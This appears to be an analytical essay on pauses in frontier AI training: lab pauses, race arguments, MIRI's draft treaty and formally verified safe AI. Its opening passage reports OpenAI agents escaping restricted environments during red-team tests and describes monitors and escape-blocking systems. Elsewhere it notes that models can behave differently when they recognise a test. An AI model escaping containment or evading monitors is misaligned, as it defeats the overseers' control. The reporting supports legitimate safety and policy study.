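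OpenAI's September pause went furthest, because it covered the company's own use of its most capable models as well as their training. But OpenAI kept some agents running and had teams of them try to break out of its restricted environments. According to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI's own services were set up, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October.

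That is decent evidence that even a short pause can be useful. In eleven days OpenAI found and closed escape routes that the models it was training might otherwise have found first. But OpenAI searched only after an actual escape prompted it to, and it alone decided when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those.

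OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as a product but did not stop its research. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The original GPT-6 Astra remained available.

Some pauses are now automatic and very limited in scope. Fortune reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model and trigger a pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic has built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and calls a human. Most of the practical benefit probably comes from making stopping a routine part of running a model, but these tools don't resolve whether a company should train a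 more capable one.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

The November delay differs from the others because Anthropic held back pretraining rather than a later stage, and because Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it. The company's latest models were then only three weeks old, so customers lost nothing they already had.

According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, Anthropic wants to protect its weights better and is reviewing its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and is moving more than a hundred others. Small-scale research and development continues. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress in January, it will wait longer.

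A six-week delay is a real concession if Amodei's description of the race is accurate. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so the delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of it. Faster progress also makes the delay more significant. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now brings about as much of that progress as twelve weeks did then. However, Anthropic's small experiments will continue during the delay. If they lead to better training methods, the run that starts in January will use them and may recover part of the lost time.

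The 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier, and it starts when training ends. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable, but staff may use it for safety and security research once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants a longer wait written into law.

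A fixed wait has little effect now but would matter more if AI research sped up. If a company produces a new generation of models every 90 days, waiting 14 days before using each new model to help develop the next would lengthen the cycle by up to about 16%, to 104 days. If automation cut the cycle to 14 days, the same wait could double it. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and if it is nearly as good, the wait will slow them very little.

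### Should a careful lab stop alone?

Anthropic fears that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds a more hopeful argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that behaves responsibly and still competes successfully shows its rivals that they can do the same, and market forces then push them to follow.

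For example, he asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate such effects because they happen quietly and without central direction.

Some evidence beyond his own experience supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies have since built comparable filters against biological weapons. But these measures leave companies free to continue development, and no rival's decision to stop has yet followed clearly from Anthropic's example. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits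 on how intelligent superintelligence may become, but this is much weaker evidence than a matching delay would have been.

Critics reply that a careful lab speeds up the race by staying in it, because it raises money, trains competitive models and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic's stock market debut, eleven days before it announced the delay, raised $81 billion, the most of any public offering on record. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He admits to mistakes in handling this tension but thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall.

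The disagreement is partly about quantities, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose two labs are racing to build the first superintelligence and are equally likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if the careful lab wins and 6% if its rival does. With both in the race, the overall risk is the average of the two, 4%. If the careful lab leaves, its rival is certain to win, so staying lowers the risk from 6% to 4%.

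Critics say the careful lab's presence makes everyone hurry and cut corners, which adds to the risk whoever wins. Staying then helps only if it adds less than two percentage points of risk. If it adds one point, the risk from staying is 5%, still below the 6% from leaving. If it adds three, the risk is 7%, and the careful lab should have left.

In general, staying helps if the added risk is smaller than *p* × (*r* − *c*), where *p* is the careful lab's chance of winning, *r* is its rival's risk and *c* is its own. This limit can easily be lower. It falls from two percentage points to one if the careful lab has only a one in four chance of winning, or to half a point if the lab is instead only slightly safer than its rival, at 5% against 6%. Other careful labs also lower the limit. With three labs equally likely to win, two at 2% and one at 6%, the risk rises only from 3.3% to 4% if one careful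 lab leaves.

The Race to the Top has the opposite effect. If the careful lab's example lowers its rival's risk from 6% to 5%, the risk if it stays is 3.5% before any hurrying, and the limit rises to 2.5 percentage points.

Nobody has measured any of these numbers for real companies, and the people with the best information have a strong stake in the answer. Each lab can also make the same calculation with itself as the careful one. If both do, both stay in the race and hurry, each believing that it is reducing the risk. I think the argument's most serious weakness is that it can justify staying in the race to almost anyone who trusts their own judgement more than their competitors'.

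The argument is also weaker against a short delay than against leaving altogether. In the two-lab example, leaving aside the effect of hurrying, suppose a delay cuts the careful lab's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. If nothing else changes, the overall risk rises from 4% to 4.2%. But if the lab uses the time to bring its own risk down from 2% to 1.5%, the overall risk is just under 4%, slightly lower than without the delay. Easing the pressure on its rival would reduce the risk further. So Anthropic can consistently refuse to leave the race and still slow down, as it did in November, provided that the time produces a real improvement in safety.

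Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although Lotz notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei also wrote that Claude had sped up the company's work on replacing outside software, a remark that pushed down the shares of several software firms. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

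Anthropic argues against stopping alone because it fears a careless rival would take over. That argument doesn't apply if all competitors have to stop at once, so it is, if anything, a reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Amodei, however, opposes a general pause on other grounds.

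## What would an international halt to frontier training involve?

A halt that bound every developer would require government action, because no company can impose one on its rivals. In 2023, supporters asked for a six-month halt and left the details open. By late 2025, they had a draft treaty that specifies how many chips anyone may keep outside a monitored site.

### From a six-month pause to a ban with conditions

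The first demand to attract wide attention came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

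More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Bengio (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*), but no pause followed. The letter gave no way to measure how powerful a system was, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that it did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Six months later Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, because their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

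The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban with no time limit. A six-month pause ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem, but this ban would be lifted only once there was both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which might take decades or never happen. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

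A government could not enforce the statement as written, because it forbids a result and nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce it. MIRI published its draft agreement a month later, partly to show how such a ban could work.

### What MIRI's draft would forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think even a 10% chance of extinction, a figure many researchers give, would be unacceptable. A version of the agreement with the same preamble, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that extinction is the expected outcome.

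Nobody knows how close a given training run would come to superintelligence, so the draft limits the computation, chips and research that developers need to build it. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a computer.

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.
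- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- For models that already exist, further training is illegal above 10²³.

The ceiling is low enough that many existing models exceed it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at four times the ceiling, and count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using all of these models, but nobody could train another on the same scale.

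However, the comparison with GPT-4 makes the ceiling look stricter than it is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that rate has held since GPT-4's release, a developer could now match the model with about a third of the computation the ceiling allows.

Before starting a training run in the monitored range, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The coalition can allow exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

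The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. These restrictions cover the design of better AI chips and methods for training one model across many sites, since distributed training would make violations harder to detect. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, could continue.

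### Who would run it and how they would check

The coalition starts with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years.

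The two governments would form an Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. Below it, a technical body would track chips, review training plans and decide which research to restrict. Other countries could join, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Joining would give them the right to buy and use AI chips, which the coalition would try to deny to countries that stayed out.

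Each country has 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared sites and to submit a register of the chips. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip widely used for training, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and the country updates it every 90 days. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

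The limit of 16 chips follows from the ceiling, because a person with 16 unregistered chips would need years to reach 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ and would reach the ceiling in about two years. No training run keeps its chips fully occupied, and at a more realistic 40% use it would take five years. Scher and colleagues also get two years, but they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic that doubles the chip's speed.

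The lower limits are easier to reach. At 40% utilization, the same 16 chips would pass the 10²² monitoring threshold in 18 days and the limit for retraining existing models in six months. Developers would still have to report such runs, but the authorities would have to rely on developers' honesty or on informants.

Inspectors also have to find out what the registered chips are doing. The draft suggests cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the operator's declared jobs to check that the results match. Another method is to allow only slow connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so the operator could still serve customers but could not practically train a large model. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

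The coalition would monitor the factories that make new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, so there are few places to watch. China has its own supply chain, but it is still much smaller.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Both members and non-members could be targeted, and the other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues made this explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences.

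The technical body can propose new thresholds as the science changes. In an emergency its director-general can change them at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. The same procedure applies to tightening and loosening the thresholds.

### The halt and current practice compared

The draft and the companies' safety frameworks give very different answers to the five questions that define a standard.

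| | Leading companies now | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Usually a dangerous ability that turns up when the company tests a trained model | The planned size of a training run, the size of a chip cluster, or the subject of a research project |
| Who must prove what? | Staff argue that the safeguards are good enough | Above the ceiling no argument helps, apart from the exceptions; in the monitored range developers must satisfy inspectors |
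| How much risk does it tolerate? | No number | No number, but the authors put the ceiling below the level at which they expect danger |
| Who decides? | The company's executives | The American and Chinese governments, advised by the technical body |
| What if the developer falls short? | The company adds safeguards, delays, or explains why it is going ahead | The run does not start; a violation can lead to sanctions and finally to force |

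The draft is least flexible on the burden of proof. It presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and even excellent safety evidence would not exempt a company from that presumption.

A limit on training computation has one advantage over the companies' tests, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test but cannot change how much computation went into its training. The limit is crude, however, since it can forbid large models that are harmless and permit small ones that are dangerous. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by ability, but nobody can yet reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

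### Could governments make it work?

The objections fit Amodei's description of a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". The most obvious obstacle is that neither government wants one, as Scher and colleagues accept. They suggest that the two countries start by making joint pledges and exchanging information about large systems, then test inspections together before agreeing to limits. MIRI is right that many policies lack political support until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it, but that is no reason to expect the right kind of crisis in time.

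A secret project is a harder problem, because each government would suspect the other of running one. How much a secret project matters depends on its size. The table assumes that the chips run at 40% of full speed. Its last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily the authorities could find the chips.

| H100s | Time to reach the ceiling | Time to match the computation used for GPT-4 | Finding the cluster |
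|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 100 years | A challenge |
| 100 | 10 months | 16 years | Starts to get difficult |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 19 months | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | Easy |

A thousand hidden H100 chips would be enough to exceed the treaty's ceiling on training computation in a month, and the coalition might not find them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so 1% of the lower figure would be enough. But a secret project with a thousand chips would need more than a year and a half to match the computation used to train a model from 2023. Because the ceiling is so low, a violator would have to go far beyond it to gain much, and a project that large would be much easier to find. The authorities could look for unusual power use, trace sales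 records and interview technicians, and the draft treaty offers asylum to anyone who reports a violation.

The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, but its own timetable allows two years for finding the smallest ones. The inspection procedure is a more serious problem. A member that suspects a hidden site can request a "challenge inspection", with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the only council members, each can block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and, in the end, on the threat of attacking another nuclear power. Still, a refusal would look suspicious, and arms control has worked before between countries that did not trust each other.

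Amodei worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. This is a strong objection to the United States pausing alone, but a much weaker one to a treaty that China has signed and the United States can verify. A shared limit on training might even suit China, because the United States is ahead and would give up more by stopping. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

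The United States also has some means of restraining China if it refused to sign. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that China is "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity. He uses this to argue for withholding chips from China while American companies press ahead, but chip controls could also support a halt.

Even perfect inspections of large data centres would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. If their efficiency tripled every year, after five years a training run at the compute ceiling would be equivalent to one using 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at today's efficiency, or twelve times GPT-4's total. To give the same protection, the limit on unregistered chips would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues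 consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

This is why the draft also restricts research, since a ceiling on computation alone would only delay the problem. The coalition would have time to react to steady improvement, but might not if progress came from a single discovery. According to an estimate in the report, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was by itself worth roughly two years of ordinary progress.

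The draft limits training but lets people keep running existing models, which has become more of a problem since November 2025. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much on their own to advance the creation of superintelligence. Amodei says models now write most of the code at the major AI companies. If existing models can help find better algorithms, the coalition would also have to monitor how people use them. The report warns that this would be more invasive, and might become impossible as models improve. A government that signed the draft now would therefore probably need stricter rules than the draft contains.

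### Would it be worth the cost?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bans on research usually do harm. They hope to keep theirs narrow and point out that it would directly affect few people. They estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and believe that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many work on methods that could be useful for both medical and general models. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Violators would face penalties, and Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

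The report's main precedent is American nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. It is still unsettled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided the question. AI also differs from nuclear physics in that thousands of people in private companies already know how to do the work. A ban could slow research by removing funding, jobs and journals, but those people would still have their knowledge. The report accepts that a few people with ordinary hardware might work on a new approach unnoticed.

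Tracking chips and researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse in this respect, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is a long way off, people would live under the controls for decades to avoid a danger that might never have come.

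The greatest drawback of a halt is probably the benefits people would miss. They could still use existing models and new ones built for narrow purposes, but a more capable general model might have helped to cure diseases sooner. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that better AI would save ten million lives a year and that a halt delayed it by thirty years. 300 million lives would be lost. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the halt would have to lower the risk by almost four percentage points to save as many lives as it lost.

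Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects thirty years of research to halve it should then support the halt. If they put the risk at 2%, they should oppose it, because even removing the risk completely would save only 160 million lives. A much smaller reduction in risk would justify the halt if future generations also count, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. However, if people evaded the halt, it might reduce the risk very little or leave the most reckless developers in the lead.

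### How would it end?

Critics worry that if chips kept accumulating during a halt, developers could abruptly scale up training once the ceiling was lifted. A company running 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization for a hundred days could perform 340 times as much computation as the ceiling allows. Society would have had no experience with the models in between, and some dangers might appear only at the new scale.

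The draft addresses this only indirectly. The council may limit chip production, and the restrictions on chip design and algorithms would leave developers with less to release. The coalition could also raise the limit in steps, through the ordinary procedure for changing thresholds. If it tripled the limit once a year, the same increase would take a little over five years, with time to study each generation. But both governments would have to keep enforcing the limit while phasing it out.

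A country that left early would pose a similar danger. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the country must surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains open to attack if it then tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues considered requiring the destruction of all AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its capacity, but decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI. They mention other options, such as switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's chips.

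The agreement itself has no end date and sets no test for lifting the ban. The accompanying report suggests some conditions:

- alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve;
- experts agree that the methods would work for superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- one internationally monitored project does the development.

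Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions specifies how many experts must agree or how long the record must be. Because the council acts by consensus, either government could keep the ban in force after everyone else thought it unnecessary. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be hard to relax so that short-term pressure cannot weaken it.

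It is also unclear how researchers would establish that record without building the systems in question. They could study existing models, including those far above the ceiling, and the coalition could permit larger runs for safety work. But a method that works on today's models might fail on a much more intelligent one, and the treaty would forbid the experiment needed to find out. Some people hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble. An AI system capable of solving the problem may already be dangerous.

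### Would Amodei oppose a halt that bound everybody?

Several of these objections depend on someone cheating or refusing to join. The writer Scott Alexander has asked Amodei to set that possibility aside and say whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant countries and companies. Mowshowitz repeats the request in his discussion of Amodei's November essay. He reads the remark about authoritarian states as an objection to the United States or Anthropic pausing while China continues, and he thinks even that problem is more manageable than Amodei suggests.

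If Amodei would accept a universal pause, he and MIRI disagree mainly about whether governments could arrange and verify one. More evidence could narrow that disagreement, such as results from American and Chinese inspectors testing the proposed methods on a few data centres. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would reject a universal pause even if governments could arrange and verify it. His opposition would then rest on his other two arguments, that the benefits are too great to postpone and that companies can develop the technology safely. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes companies can do so safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

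Amodei has promised to stop if safety proves impossible, so he agrees with MIRI that some evidence would justify stopping. But he would let training continue until then, while MIRI would forbid it until there was evidence that it could be safe.

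## What would it take to prove an AI system safe?

The strictest evidence of safety proposed so far is a mathematical proof. Engineers already prove some properties of software and computer chips, and proponents of an approach called guaranteed safe AI want to extend the method to powerful AI systems.

### Proving a property of a program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, whatever input it receives. For example, a program might return the absolute value of a whole number by flipping the sign if the number is negative and otherwise returning it unchanged. The property to prove is that the result is never negative.

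Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which gives a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in that range, so when a typical processor flips its sign, the result is the same negative number. A program that flips the sign of its input therefore fails for exactly one of 4.3 billion possible inputs. A tester who tries a million random numbers has about one chance in 4,300 of finding it.

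Anyone who tries to prove the property will find the mistake. Zero and positive numbers come back unchanged. Numbers from −2,147,483,647 to −1 become positive numbers that fit in the range. The proof fails for the lowest number because its positive counterpart is too large for the range. If the programmer adds a rule that returns 2,147,483,647 for that number, the three cases cover every input and the proof is complete.

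A computer could also test all 4.3 billion inputs in a few seconds. But a program that takes two such numbers has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A proof might need only a few more cases.

But the proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. A program that always returns zero also never returns a negative number, so the programmer still has to state how the result should relate to the input.

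Finding a proof can be very hard because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is much easier. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker with only 300 lines of code that can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker and understand the statement being proved.

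It took programmers enormous effort to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. They recall that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and that users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, which requires three things besides the AI itself:

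- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which shows how far the AI meets the specification in the world that the model describes, and produces a certificate that others can check.

The absolute-value program needed no world model because the property concerned only its input and output, but proving a drug dose safe requires one because the dose's safety depends on what happens in the patient's body.

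Let *π* be the AI's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The world model *m* gives the possible results of each action. The specification *ψ* assigns the policy and world model together a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system kills someone within a year. The verifier computes *ψ*(*π*, *m*), or a range guaranteed to contain it, and the system passes if the result is within the permitted limits.

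Suppose the limit is one in a million. A system passes if the verifier shows that the probability is at most one in two million. If the verifier can only show that it is at most one in a thousand, the uncertainty counts against the developer and the system fails, even though it may be safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For world models there are six levels:

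- Level 0: there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained simulator predicts what will happen, but nobody can see how it works.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates models of cause and effect, and researchers test whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: human experts have fully audited the models of cause and effect.
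- Level 4: somebody has formally verified that the models are sound simplifications of the basic laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model is necessary, because the guarantee holds in every possible world.

The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every context, which is probably out of reach. Level 6 covers broad safety properties that take substantial effort to express formally. Engineers today routinely write narrower specifications, such as that a robot will not hit anything or that a drone will stay inside a given region. Developers can also train a model to learn a specification from human judgements. But even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data would fit several specifications equally well, and the learned specification is usually hard to inspect.

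The verifier has the longest scale.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random, to cover more situations |
| 4 | Uses an automated tool that changes its inputs in response to the system's answers |
| 5 | Does the same, but also looks at the system's internal states |
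| 6 | Samples inputs in a way that would eventually cover all of them if it ran forever |
| 7 | Does the same, but searches the likeliest trouble spots first |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require Level 8 or higher. Most of the tests labs now describe in their system cards would fall between Levels 1 and 4. For instance, standard question sets belong at Level 2 and automated red teaming at Level 4.

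### An insulin pump

A simplified insulin pump shows how the parts work together. A neural network reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and requests a dose. Too much insulin can make the wearer's blood glucose dangerously low, so the specification requires that glucose never fall below 70 milligrams per decilitre.

The world model makes four assumptions (the numbers are invented). Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 50 in total, spread over several hours. Nothing else lowers glucose. The sensor never reads more than 15 too high. The pump delivers exactly the commanded dose and accurately tracks how much insulin is still active.

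A small program between the network and the pump caps each dose. It calculates a floor by subtracting 15 from the sensor reading for sensor error and another 50 for each unit of active insulin. If the reading is 200 and half a unit is active, the floor is 200 − 15 − 25 = 160. That is 90 above the limit, so the program allows at most 90 / 50 = 1.8 units, even if the network requests five.

The proof uses the true floor, which is the actual glucose level minus 50 for each unit of active insulin. When a unit takes effect, glucose falls by at most 50, but that unit's 50 is no longer subtracted, so the floor does not fall. Only a new dose can lower the floor, and the program never allows a dose that would take it below 70. Glucose is never below the floor, so if the floor starts at 70 or more, glucose can never fall below 70.

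The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it would hold even if the network were badly trained or even hostile. The floor serves as a certificate, a mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find. Ammann thinks certificates could also work for a neural network that controls a power grid, where a direct proof of stability may be impossible to find. Engineers would train another AI system to search for the certificate, then check it with a small, trusted program.

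Exercise lowers glucose without any insulin, which violates one of the certificate's assumptions. The engineers could subtract an allowance for exercise, but the pump would then deliver less insulin, and high glucose is dangerous too. The specification sets no upper limit on glucose, so a pump that never delivered insulin would meet it and could kill a person with type 1 diabetes within days. A second requirement could set that limit, but the engineers would then need a model of what the wearer eats.

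### Allowing only proven systems to run

Tegmark and Omohundro want a guarantee before a system is used, and they also want the hardware to block anything that lacks one. A developer would attach a proof to each program, and the chip would check the proof before running the program. Drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would have similar checks. Someone who wanted to make a virus with an AI system's help would then face a barrier at every step, from designing the virus to making its DNA.

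A "provably compliant system", in their terms, is any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets its formal specification. They would apply this standard first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them. A program without a valid proof would not run, so enforcement would not depend on courts or fines.

They also expect that powerful systems of this kind will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Developers would still train neural networks to discover useful methods, and other AI systems would rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs. They argue that neural networks' great advantage is in learning, so the final code need not be slower than the networks.

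Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI depends partly on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find it. The logic is sound, but a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search doesn't show that a system is unsafe. The theorem also applies only to the mathematical description of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to extend the proofs to the hardware, with sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys.

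Chips already in use don't check for such proofs. Governments would have to find these chips and either replace or control them, so hidden chips would be as big a problem as they are for MIRI's treaty. But the proofs could make cooperation easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that countries with little trust in each other could check the same certificate against the same specification, which is much simpler than inspecting each other's training runs.

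### A general assistant

A general assistant writes code, uses tools and talks to people about almost anything. Parts of this work suit formal verification well. If a company asks the assistant to translate a program into another language, the specification can require that the new version behave identically to the old one and have no security flaws of certain kinds. The world model then only has to describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do.

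Engineers could also verify the software that confines an assistant. They might prove, for example, that the assistant can connect only to approved addresses. Such a proof could rule out the kind of weakness that let OpenAI's agents escape in September.

Conversation is much harder to prove safe, because an assistant can do harm through an approved channel. Whether its advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the world model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the model instead list everything a person might do, without predicting which, and that the verifier show the system is safe in every case.

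This works for a self-driving car, which can leave room for anything a pedestrian could physically do in the next two seconds, but it works badly for conversation. Some reader could do something terrible after almost any answer, so if the list includes every possible reaction, only an assistant that never answers would pass. Leaving out unlikely reactions requires a justification, and nobody has a good enough theory of human behaviour to provide one.

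The specification is just as difficult, since it needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose scoring each outcome from 0 to 1 and setting a default, the score people would normally expect in that situation. Under their definition, an action causes harm if its outcome scores below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an assistant tells a user that a lump can wait, and the user's health ends up at 0.5, when recommending a scan would have led to 0.9. With a default of 0.8, the advice caused harm. But perhaps the user couldn't afford a doctor and would have expected an outcome of 0.4 without the assistant. If 0.4 is the default, the same advice was harmless. The definition makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose a default for every kind of situation the assistant might meet. The paper describes the definition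 as a starting point and says that using it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

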